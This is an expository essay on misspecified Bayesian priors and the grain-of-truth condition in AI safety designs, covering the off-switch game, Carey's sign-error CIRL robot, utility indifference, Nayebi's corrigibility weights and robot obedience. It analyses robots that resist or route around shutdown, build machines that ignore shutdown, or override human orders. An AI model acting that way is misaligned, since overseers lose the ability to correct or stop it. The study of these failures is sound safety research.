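# Misspecified priors and the grain-of-truth requirement in Bayesian safety mechanisms

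## What a Bayesian learner does when the truth is missing from its prior

A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to a set of possible explanations and updates them as observations arrive. Several proposals for safe AI rely on this kind of learning. In one, a robot that is unsure what people want lets them switch it off. In another, a guardrail (a check on proposed actions) blocks any action that is too likely to cause harm according to some plausible theory of the world. The proofs behind such proposals assume that the learner gave the correct explanation a probability above zero from the start. That is easy to arrange for a coin, but it is hard to see how anybody would even check it for the whole world or for what people value.

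### Updating, and why zero stays zero

A Bayesian learner has a set of possible explanations for its data, called its hypothesis class. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe, and its likelihood is the probability it assigned to the data the learner observed. The prior is the probability the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the data, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Using Bayes' rule, the learner computes the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the sum of these products over all hypotheses so that the posteriors add up to 1.

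Take a learner that allows only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 80% of the time, and gives each a prior of one half. One toss comes up heads. The products are 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so after the division the 80% hypothesis stands at about 0.73 and the 30% hypothesis at about 0.27. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes the same rule compactly:

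$$w(P \mid x) = w(P)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $w(P)$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $P$, $P(x)$ is the probability $P$ gives to the data $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the learner's overall prediction, the prior-weighted average of $P(x)$ over all hypotheses. A hypothesis gains weight exactly when it gives the data a higher probability than that average.

Suppose the coin really lands heads 60% of the time. The learner left that hypothesis out, which amounts to giving it a prior of zero. Zero times any likelihood is zero, so its probability stays at zero even after a million tosses with 600,000 heads. If the learner had instead given the 60% hypothesis one chance in a million and split the rest evenly, every 100 tosses with 60 heads would multiply its odds against the 80% hypothesis by about 35,000. At that rate, the two would be equally probable after roughly 125 tosses.

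Realizability is the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the class, and misspecification is the failure of that assumption. If every hypothesis gives probability zero to something that then happens, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the posterior is undefined, which a designer would presumably notice. The learner with the 30% and 80% hypotheses never runs into this problem, because both hypotheses give every outcome a positive probability, so it can go on updating forever.

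### The grain of truth

The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players in an infinitely repeated game who each begin with beliefs about the others' strategies. If those beliefs are compatible with the players' actual strategies, Bayesian updating eventually leads to accurate predictions of play. This result depends on what "compatible" means, and the literature now uses "grain of truth" for two conditions of different strength.

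The stronger condition is that the true distribution $P$ has positive prior probability $w$. The learner's distribution $Q$ is an average in which $P$ has weight $w$, so $Q(x) \geq w\,P(x)$ for every finite run of data $x$. Leike calls this relation dominance, or "grain of truth". A forecaster's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, added up over all observations. The inequality means that the learner's total log loss never exceeds that of $P$ by more than $\ln(1/w)$. If $w$ is one in a million, that limit is 13.8, however many observations there are. A learner that kept making errors of a fixed size would eventually exceed the limit, so its errors must shrink toward zero.

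The weaker condition is absolute continuity of the true distribution with respect to the learner's beliefs, which means that any event to which the learner gives probability zero also has true probability zero. Events here include facts about the entire infinite sequence, such as the long-run frequency of heads. Leike gives an example that meets this condition but not dominance. A coin lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tail, and from then on it is fair. The learner is certain that the coin is fair throughout. The learner's probability for a run of $t$ heads is $(3/4)^t$ times the true probability. This ratio shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, so no fixed $w$ works and dominance fails. But a tail eventually comes with probability 1, and the learner's beliefs are correct from then on, so absolute continuity holds. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form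 (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses separate names for the two conditions on beliefs about the environment. It calls absolute continuity the "grain of truth property" and positive prior weight the "strong" version, which implies the other.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the weaker condition is enough for a learner's forecasts to merge with the true ones. If the true distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the learner's beliefs, then with probability one the largest gap between the two forecasts, over every event in the whole remaining future, goes to zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, sets out the proof using the ratio between the true probability of the data so far and the learner's probability of the same data. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio converges to a finite, positive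 limit. Once it has stopped changing, new data no longer favour the truth over the learner's beliefs, which can only be because the two now give similar forecasts. Leike credits later work by Kalai and Lehrer with the converse, that merging in this strong sense requires absolute continuity, under a mild side condition on finite sequences.

Giving every finite sequence of observations a positive probability does not make a Bayesian learner safe. For example, a learner may be certain that a coin lands heads 1/3 of the time when the true rate is 2/3. No finite sequence of tosses can contradict the learner outright, because it gives each one a positive probability. But it gives probability zero to the event that heads make up more than half of the tosses in the long run, which has true probability one. Absolute continuity therefore fails, and the learner stays wrong forever.

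In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that a grain of truth is enough for a Bayesian learner to identify the true distribution when the data are independent draws from it. If the hypotheses form a countable list of distinct distributions and the truth has positive prior weight, its posterior converges to 1. They also give a counterexample showing that this need not happen when the data are dependent. The learner's forecasts still merge with those of the true distribution, but it may never learn which of several hypotheses with the same forecasts is true.

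A learner with a smooth prior over every possible bias of a coin gives probability zero to each exact value, 60% included, so it has no grain of truth in either sense. It still learns the bias. In QuantEcon's example, a coin lands heads 65% of the time, and two learners start with forecasts of 11% and 89% heads. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply here, but both forecasts converge to 65%. Such a learner's prior puts positive mass on every neighbourhood of the truth, however small. A learner can therefore do without a grain of truth if its prior covers hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth, but serious trouble starts when the prior leaves a gap around the truth.

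### When the truth lies at a distance

To say which wrong hypothesis wins, one needs a measure of wrongness. The KL divergence of a hypothesis $H$ from the true distribution $P$ is the average log-likelihood advantage of the truth over $H$:

$$D(P \,\|\, H) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{H(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. By Bayes' rule, each observation $x$ adds $\ln(A(x)/B(x))$ to the log odds of hypothesis $A$ against hypothesis $B$. If the data are independent, the average addition tends to $D(P\|B) - D(P\|A)$ by the law of large numbers. So if $A$ is nearer than $B$ to the truth $P$, its log odds grow at a steady rate without limit. The posterior therefore concentrates on the hypothesis nearest the truth, which is the truth itself, with divergence zero, if the truth is on the list.

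The general result goes back to Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Under certain regularity conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a set that Berk calls the asymptotic carrier. With independent data, this is the set of hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For a finite list of hypotheses, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) needs only weak conditions: if the divergences are finite, one hypothesis is nearest to the truth and every candidate has a positive prior, the posterior concentrates on the nearest hypothesis. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend the result to very large classes, such as all regression curves of a certain smoothness. They require that the prior put enough mass near the closest point and that the class not be too complex. These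 two conditions also determine how fast the posterior concentrates.

Back to the coin that lands heads 60% of the time:

- The 30% hypothesis has divergence 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.192.
- The 80% hypothesis has divergence 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105.

The 80% hypothesis therefore gains about 0.087 in log odds per toss. It leads by $e^{8.7}$, or about 6,000 to 1, after 100 typical tosses (60 of them heads), and by around $10^{38}$ to 1 after 1,000. More data makes the learner more confident in a false hypothesis, and nothing in the posterior indicates that both candidates are wrong.

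In about a quarter of 100-toss runs, the coin lands heads 56 times or fewer, which puts the 30% hypothesis ahead. With 50 heads, it leads by about 800,000 to 1. A short run can therefore leave the learner extremely confident in either of two false hypotheses, depending on luck. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that the 30% hypothesis leads is only about 0.5%.

If the two candidates are equally wrong, which happens for this pair when the true rate of heads is about 56.1%, the effect of luck never fades. The log odds then follow a random walk with no drift, and their swings grow as the square root of the number of tosses. At 100 tosses, a swing of one standard deviation already means odds of about 65,000 to 1. The posterior will put nearly all its weight on one hypothesis, later on the other, and keep switching forever. Berk noted that the posterior can stay within the asymptotic carrier without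 ever converging to anything.

The same pattern appears in scientific practice. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, sought to explain why Bayesian estimates of evolutionary trees so often have implausibly high posterior probabilities. They found that when the competing models are all wrong and nearly equally so, the method tends to assign a high probability to one and reject the rest. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* provides a more direct test from neuroscience. It describes a Bayesian procedure for inferring which model of brain wiring produced a given wiring diagram. When the researchers removed the model that had generated the diagram and reran the inference, the posterior concentrated on one or two of the remaining models, generally those most like the missing one, rather than spreading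 evenly, which could have signaled that something was wrong.

### Why this is worse for safety than for prediction

This is often tolerable in forecasting. The learner that has settled on 80% has a log loss 0.105 higher per toss than it would have if it predicted with the true probability. This excess keeps accumulating, whereas a grain of truth would cap the total, but 80% is still the better of the two hypotheses for forecasting more tosses of the same coin.

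Safety mechanisms instead use the posterior to estimate the probability that an untried action will cause harm, often of a kind that has not happened yet. Suppose there is a button next to the coin, and the learner's two hypotheses are now "80% heads, and the button is harmless" and "30% heads, and the button causes damage". In truth the rate is 60% and the button causes damage. Before the first toss, the learner puts the probability of damage at one half, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1% blocks the button. After 100 typical tosses, the probability is about 1 in 6,000 and the guardrail allows the button to be pressed, even though nobody has tried it and all the evidence was about the coin.

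Because the coin's bias has no bearing on the button, a better prior for this toy example would treat the two as independent, and the guardrail would keep blocking. But a hypothesis about the world, such as a theory of chemistry or of a person's wishes, fixes its predictions for familiar and unfamiliar cases together, which is why one can learn about unfamiliar cases from familiar ones at all. This helps when the prior includes the truth. When it doesn't, the learner comes to favor the hypothesis that best fits the familiar cases and adopts its predictions for the unfamiliar ones, whatever they happen to be.

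*The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) includes a calculation in which two hypotheses are equally close to the truth but disagree about an outcome that never occurs. There are four possible outcomes. In truth, the first two each occur half the time and the last two never occur. One hypothesis assigns them probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.15, 0.05), and the other assigns (0.4, 0.4, 0.05, 0.15). The second gives the fourth outcome three times the probability that the first does, yet both have the same KL divergence from the truth, because KL divergence weights each outcome by its true probability. If the fourth outcome is a disaster that becomes possible only once the system starts to act in new ways, a learner cannot distinguish the two hypotheses using any amount of data from before that change.

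Harms that occur only rarely in the data influence the posterior only slightly more than harms that never occur. Suppose a harm has a true rate of 1 in 10,000 observations and a hypothesis puts it at 1 in a million. The understatement lowers that hypothesis's log odds by about 0.00036 per observation on average. The 80% hypothesis's edge over its rival was 0.087, about 240 times as large, so a modest advantage on everyday data easily outweighs a hundredfold error about the harm.

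Not every misspecified model is dangerous. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who fits a regression curve and wrongly assumes bell-shaped errors can still recover the right curve, because the mistake is in the error distribution and only the curve is of interest. Other mistakes do affect the estimate of interest. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that the KL-nearest parameter may be neither meaningful nor desirable, particularly when the data include contamination or outliers, to which the divergence is very sensitive. Whether a mistake is harmful depends on how the model is wrong, which cannot be learned from the posterior.

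The posterior only ranks hypotheses against one another. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I*, for example, compares the hypothesis that a success rate equals some fixed value with the hypothesis that it lies below that value, with all lower rates equally likely. After $n$ successes in a row, the data favour the first hypothesis by $n+1$ to 1, whatever the fixed value is. If that value is 1%, then 100 successes out of 100 favour the 1% hypothesis by 101 to 1.

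Statisticians have tools for checking absolute fit, but these are not part of Bayes' rule. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*, which discusses drug trials and the danger of drawing overconfident conclusions from them, recommends posterior predictive checks, which compare data generated by the fitted model with the real observations. Such a check would quickly show that the coin learner's model is wrong. Under the 80% hypothesis, the expected number of heads in 100 tosses is 80, with a standard deviation of 4, so the actual 60 is five standard deviations too low. A designer could then widen the hypothesis class. But the check can't test predictions about the button, because there are no observations of it. If the list had included "60% heads, and the button is harmless", the learner would have passed the check and still been wrong about the damage.

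## The off-switch robot with a sign error in its reward model

The coin learner had nobody to ask about the button. If someone standing next to the button knew whether it causes damage and could switch the learner off, a wrong posterior would be much less dangerous, as long as the learner left the off switch alone. But the learner may well disable the switch. A machine with nearly any goal has a reason to do this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that uncertainty about the goal can reverse this incentive. The robot in the paper tries to do what a human wants, doesn't know exactly what that is, and treats the human's use of the switch as evidence of what they want.

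### The game and its theorem

The robot has thought of an action that would be worth $U$ to the human, where $U$ may be negative. It can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields $U$;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it, yielding $U$, or switches the robot off, yielding 0.

The human knows $U$. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, and has no goal of its own besides making $U$ high.

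A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and presses the switch when $U$ is negative. Waiting therefore yields $\max(U,0)$, the larger of $U$ and zero. That is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, whatever $U$ turns out to be, so the same holds for the averages:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value the robot expects from waiting, and the right side is the value it expects from the better of acting and switching off. If a robot gives probability 0.6 to $U = +4$ and 0.4 to $U = -6$, acting is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0 on average, the same as switching off. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, because the human stops the action when $U = -6$.

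The advantage of waiting is the smaller of the expected benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off and the expected harm it would risk by acting. Both are 2.4 here. The advantage is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, so in those cases it strictly prefers to wait. Even a robot that is 99.9% sure its action is good gains a little by waiting for a rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected payoff.

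The dependence on the prior is easy to miss because the theorem does not constrain the true $U$. Suppose the robot considers only +4 and +1, again with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Acting is worth 2.8. Waiting is also worth 2.8, because the robot expects that a rational human would never press the switch. If the human makes the wrong choice 1% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.99 × 2.8 = 2.772, so the robot acts. If the true value is −6, the human would almost certainly have stopped the action had the robot waited. With the first prior, the same error rate would hardly have mattered, because waiting would still have been worth 2.352, against 0 for acting.

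A grain of truth helps this robot only if its prior probability is large enough. Suppose the robot gives −6 a prior probability $p$ and scales down the probabilities of the other two hypotheses to make room. Waiting lowers the reward by 0.028 on average if one of the good hypotheses is true and raises it by 5.94 if the bad one is, so the robot waits only when $p$ is above about 0.47%. A prior of one in a million was enough for the coin learner because it had plenty of tosses to learn from, but this robot has to decide whether to wait before it sees how the human responds.

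Making the robot as uncertain as possible also has a drawback. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at picking actions worth proposing, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in this game. A robot with another source might disable its switch, learn from that source, and then decide.

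### A human who makes mistakes

Sometimes a robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. To study less extreme cases, they suppose that the human allows the action with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$. Mistakes are then common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is, and a larger $\beta$ means a more error-prone human. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its gain from waiting is

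$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of what the human knows, and it is proportional to the variance of the robot's belief. The second term is the loss from waiting if the switch went off at random. As the variance goes to zero, only the second term remains, so a robot that is certain of $U$ waits only if the human is perfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five summary statistics.

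In these models the robot starts out with its beliefs in place. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let it learn them. In a signalling game, an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one, who then acts. Here the human's message is a list of comparisons, such as preferring one risotto recipe to another. The robot infers the human's utility from these with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of an unknown function that gives a margin of error with each estimate. It can then carry out a new option, keep the status quo or defer. The human is boundedly rational, which in the main version means that random noise disturbs the utility of each option at the moment of choice. Clear cases mostly come out right and close ones are nearly a coin flip. Whether deferring is the robot's best move depends on both players:

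| | Robot certain of the utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational human** | Ties with the best alternative | Always optimal |
| **Boundedly rational human** | Never optimal | Optimal if the human's knowledge outweighs the noise |

Suppose the robot is certain that the new option is better by 1, and the noise on each option has a standard deviation of 1. It expects the human to choose correctly 76% of the time, so it expects to lose 0.24 by asking. If answering the robot's question also reduces the human's utility, a robot that is certain which option is better never defers, even to a rational human.

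The "never optimal" result holds whenever the robot's posterior is a single point, even if that point is wrong, so a robot that is certain but mistaken also refuses to defer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not estimate human utility with models that give no measure of uncertainty. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and 30 noisy comparisons, and computed the best move for four kinds of robot. The robot with a point estimate never deferred. The other three approximated the full posterior in different ways and made similar decisions.

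But the simulated utilities came from a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that the robots used to learn them. The simulations therefore test what happens when a robot discards its uncertainty, not what happens when its hypothesis class is wrong. Uncertainty is little help if all the values a robot considers are on the same side of zero, as with the robot that considers only +4 and +1. Benavoli and colleagues also assume that both players know the prior, which they concede is unlikely in real applications.

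A perfectly rational human who knows less than the robot can cause similar trouble. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where each player may have private information, a robot playing optimally sometimes avoids shutdown. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less to the human.

### A robot with the wrong sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a robot whose confidence comes from a programming error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human values from what the human does. Here the human's reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and known only to the human. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta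 = 1$.

Before the robot chooses, the human recommends a path. The robot uses the recommendation as evidence about $\theta$. It assumes that the human has a more than 99% chance of recommending the best action and otherwise recommends one at random.

In 90% of cases, the robot has the correct reward model. In the other 10%, a programmer made a sign error, so the robot values the risky path at $2 + 52\theta$. Its prior over $\theta$ is correct in both cases, but the robot assigns zero probability to its formula being wrong.

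The correct robot behaves well. When the human recommends the safe path, it infers that $\theta$ is almost certainly 1 and complies. When the human recommends the risky path, the robot puts the probability of $\theta = 1$ below 0.5%. The risky path is then worth at least 1.74 in expectation, which beats 1, so it complies again. The faulty robot values the risky path at either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes that path whatever the human recommends. The best the human can achieve is as follows:

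| Reward model | $\theta$ | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | 2 | +0.90 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | 1 | +0.45 |
| Faulty | 0 | 5% | 2 | +0.10 |
| Faulty | 1 | 5% | −50 | −2.50 |

The total is −1.05. No human policy has a positive expected value, because the human's advice has no effect in the last row and the other three rows can't offset that row's loss.

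Carey next adds a shutdown option. Partway along the risky path, the robot reaches a "button state", where the human can order it to shut down for a payoff of 0. Unlike the switch in the original game, this order works only if the robot chooses to follow it. The faulty robot expects 2 or 54 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it carries on. The best achievable value is still −1.05.

Bayesian updating doesn't reveal the robot's mistake. Under the faulty reward model, a human would want the robot to carry on whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1. A shutdown order could therefore only be a slip, with the same probability of less than 1% under both hypotheses. Because the order is equally likely under both, it leaves the posterior at 50/50, even if the human repeats it a thousand times.

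### Why the theorem still stands

In the off-switch theorem, the robot is uncertain about the same quantity $U$ that guides the human's choice. Carey notes that this theorem, like a related result on obedience by Milli and colleagues, assumes that the robot's posterior is correct. The faulty robot's posterior is incorrect and stays incorrect, because no value of $\theta$ makes the formula $2 + 52\theta$ describe the harm. The theorem guarantees a strict gain from waiting only if the robot assigns some probability to harm, and this robot assigns none. Its values of 2 and 54 correspond to the +4 and +1 in the earlier example.

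A small grain of truth in the prior would have prevented the failure in this game. Suppose the robot's hypothesis class contained both formulas, with a prior of only 1% on the correct one. If $\theta$ is 1 and the human recommends the safe path, the recommendation fits the correct formula but would be a mistake under the faulty one. The posterior probability of the −50 outcome rises to about 50%, and the robot takes the safe path. The human can therefore correct an error that the designers allowed for in the prior, even if they considered the truth unlikely, but errors they didn't include remain a problem.

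Carey thinks such errors are realistic. Like a sign error, a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate (how heavily the robot weights later rewards) could cause similar failures. Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, each of which would need to preserve whatever the robot might later have to learn. A shutdown button is meant to work when other precautions have failed, and designers who could guarantee a flawless prior and reward model would have much less need of one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work.

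Others have since made related objections. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an uncertain AI might not defer because it might not value learning, or might value learning but not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human as conditions for the theorem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the theorem presupposes a robot that already tries to maximise the human's utility, and that building one is an unsolved problem.

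### Taking the decision away from the robot

In Carey's next game, the programmers bypass the robot's judgement about shutdown by hard-coding it to shut down when told to. It reasons as before about everything else. The human recommends the safe path at the start and orders a shutdown if the robot reaches the button state anyway. A correct robot takes the safe path and earns 1, while a faulty one goes to the button state and shuts down, earning 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A human who also lets the robot use the risky path when $\theta$ is 0 can raise this to 1.45, which is the earlier −1.05 plus the 2.5 previously lost to the faulty robot.

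This works only if the robot can't reach the harm without passing through a button state. The faulty robot expects the human to occasionally order a shutdown by mistake, and since it must obey, the only sure way to prevent a mistaken shutdown is to avoid the button state. If there is a way around that state, the robot takes it, even when the human error rate is a fraction of a percent, and the expected value is negative again.

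Designers could offer the robot a large reward for shutting down, so that it has no incentive to avoid the button. But they don't know which robots are faulty, so the correct ones would get the same offer and shut down too, and the human would get no benefit from any of them.

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the shutdown reward more carefully. The robot receives exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so it neither seeks nor resists shutdown. In Carey's simplest version, the designers calculate this reward at the button state, and small differences between routes then decide the outcome. If the detour gives the robot slightly less reward than the direct route, it goes through the button state, and the human can get 0.9 again. If the detour gives slightly more, perhaps because the robot can put the switch's hardware to some other use,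 it avoids the button and the game is lost.

The designers could instead set the payment equal to the value of the detour. The robot would then be indifferent between the two routes, and the theory would no longer determine which it takes. They could add a rule that the robot defers to the human whenever it is indifferent, but it would then defer at every button state, and Carey objects that this removes the point of giving it any autonomy.

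Carey and Everitt (2023) prove in *Human Control* that utility indifference does work under four conditions. The first, which resembles a grain of truth, is that every instruction the human might give has positive probability, whatever the robot does. Second, the robot's earlier actions must leave it able to obey. This condition fails if the robot has built a second machine that ignores shutdown orders, and an indifferent robot has no reason not to build one. Third, the human must remain vigilant, which means requesting shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected value than stopping. Fourth, shutting down must do no harm on average.

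In a variant called causal indifference, the robot prepares for both possible instructions as if its behaviour could not affect which one it gets. This removes the positive-probability condition and gives the robot a reason to keep itself and any machines it builds able to obey, though it still has no reason to keep the human properly informed.

The difficulty with second machines goes back to the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues that began research on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that accept correction. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), that paper proved that the designs it considered failed the requirement about second machines and called the problem wide open.

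### A small module that does not rely on the prior

Carey's own proposal is to make the shutdown mechanism depend on as little of the robot as possible. A small, simple module would watch for shutdown commands, with code that programmers could ideally verify rigorously. Three things would have to hold even if the prior, the reward model or the robot's list of available actions were wrong:

- The module can override the robot's actions.
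- The robot has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The robot has some small incentive to keep it.

The first requirement is ordinary engineering, and meeting it is enough to restore the 0.9 when there is no way around the button. The other two are harder to get from verified code because they concern the incentives of the rest of the robot, which follow from the prior and reward model that may be wrong. Even a flawless module has no effect if the robot has taken the detour. Carey considers it feasible to describe systems that meet all three requirements within the CIRL framework but does not construct one.

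The module also needs a definition of shutdown. Carey and Everitt observe that cutting the system's power may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and ineffective if it has already passed its work to other agents.

### Deference as a separate goal

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, no longer tries to derive deference from uncertainty. The robot has five separate utilities: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. It maximises their weighted sum, with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5$ chosen so that the task can't outbid the safety terms. The deference utility is +1 for waiting and −1 for either acting without approval or switching itself off. If the task reward never exceeds $B$ in size, the condition that protects deference is

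$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\,\alpha_5$$

In Carey's game, the faulty robot sees task rewards of up to 54, so $B = 54$. Weights of 219 for deference, 110 for truthfulness, 109 for reversibility and 1 for the task satisfy the inequality. If the robot acts instead of waiting, it loses 2 × 219 = 438 in the deference term and can gain at most 220 + 109 + 108 = 437 from the other three. So the robot waits even if it is certain that the risky path is worth 54, and the human can stop it. Nayebi's single-step theorem holds for any division of information between the two players, and for error-prone humans. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the design as satisfying the corrigibility criteria without requiring uncertainty about preferences.

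A fixed bonus of this kind works only while the task reward stays bounded. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a follow-up to the signalling-game paper, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that a robot with many tasks can add up their rewards, so the bonus for obeying a shutdown command would have to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would not work either, because it would make negligible the differences between tasks that the robot needs to do any of them well. They recommend a strict ranking instead, in which the robot first compares options on whether they comply with the command and considers the task only to break ties. Designers should build this ranking in, since a robot that had to learn it from examples of human preferences might get it wrong. They leave open how to implement it.

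Nayebi's approach prevents a sign error in the task reward from undermining deference, but only if the deference term is correct. If the robot learns the five utilities from data, Nayebi bounds the probability of a safety failure by a constant times the sum of two errors, one in the learned utilities and one in the robot's planning. The error in the learned utilities is the largest over every possible history of the game, including situations unlike any in the training data. Engineers can usually measure the average error on test data, but a low average does not bound the largest error. With the weights above, if the sign of the deference term were flipped, that term would be 438 higher for acting than for waiting, and the robot would never wait.

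Nayebi also extends the guarantee to many steps, with the robot discounting each further step by a factor $\gamma$, but only under severe conditions. Each of three safety margins must exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest weighted task reward. One of those margins is smaller than $\alpha_4$, and $B_{\max}$ is more than four times $\alpha_4$, so the conditions can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. The robot would have to value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now, whereas typical discount factors in reinforcement learning are above 0.9.

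In the single-step game, the robot waits for approval whenever it can, so the human has to judge every action it proposes. The proof that the human is better off assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutting down is harmless on average. Nayebi proves that without such assumptions, a robot can satisfy the shutdown criteria and still do more harm than good by carrying out a harmful action that an inattentive human approved.

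## The obedient robot that lacks a feature humans care about

Nayebi's robot leaves every decision to the human, so it can do no better than the human's judgement. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked in *Should Robots be Obedient?* what people give up by building such a robot and when one that sometimes disobeys would serve them better. The answer depends on whether the robot's reward model includes everything the human cares about.

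### Orders as evidence

In each round of their game, the human orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot then takes whichever action it thinks best. Every action $a$ has a list of features $\phi(a)$, which are measurable properties such as how long it takes or how close it brings a cup of coffee to a laptop. The reward is the weighted sum $\theta \cdot \phi(a)$. Both players want a high reward, but only the human knows the weights $\theta$. The human makes mistakes, ordering action $a$ with a probability proportional to

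$$\exp\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \phi(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

As in the off-switch game, a larger $\beta$ means a more error-prone human. The robot estimates $\theta$ from the orders and takes the action that is best according to that estimate.

Milli and colleagues measure the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it earns on average compared with following the order. A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so a positive advantage requires some disobedience.

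Their first theorem is that a Bayesian robot with a correct posterior has an advantage of zero or more in every round. The reward is linear in $\theta$, so the expected reward of an action depends only on the posterior mean of $\theta$. The robot picks the action with the highest expected reward from the available actions, which include the ordered one, so its expected reward is at least what it would get by obeying. If the human never errs, this robot always obeys. If the human does err and the robot's estimate converges to the true weights, the robot ends up following only optimal orders and earns as much as if it had known $\theta$.

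Like the off-switch theorem, this one assumes a correct posterior, which Carey's faulty robot lacked. The convergence argument also requires a grain of truth. Milli and colleagues rely on a classic result that the posterior mean converges to the true weights if the prior puts non-zero mass on them.

### An order the robot cannot follow

A robot of this kind can't follow an order unless some $\theta$ in its hypothesis class makes the ordered action optimal. Milli and colleagues illustrate this with three actions and two features. The last column of the table below extends their example with a third feature that the human cares about and the robot lacks. The true weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 3, and only $a_2$ has the third feature.

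| Action | Features the robot sees | Reward in the robot's model | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (−1, −1) | $-(\theta_1+\theta_2)$ | −1 |
| $a_2$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| $a_3$ | (1, 1) | $\theta_1+\theta_2$ | 1 |

In the robot's model, $a_3$ is best if $\theta_1+\theta_2$ is positive and $a_1$ is best if it is negative. If the sum is zero, all three actions tie. So no weights make $a_2$ the only best action.

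The human sensibly orders $a_2$. The robot's best explanation for the order is that $\theta_1+\theta_2$ is close to zero and the human hardly cares which action it takes. Each repetition of the order moves its estimate closer to zero. But if the prior even slightly favours a positive sum, the posterior mean stays slightly positive forever. The robot takes $a_3$ in every round, earning 1 each time instead of the 3 it would earn by obeying.

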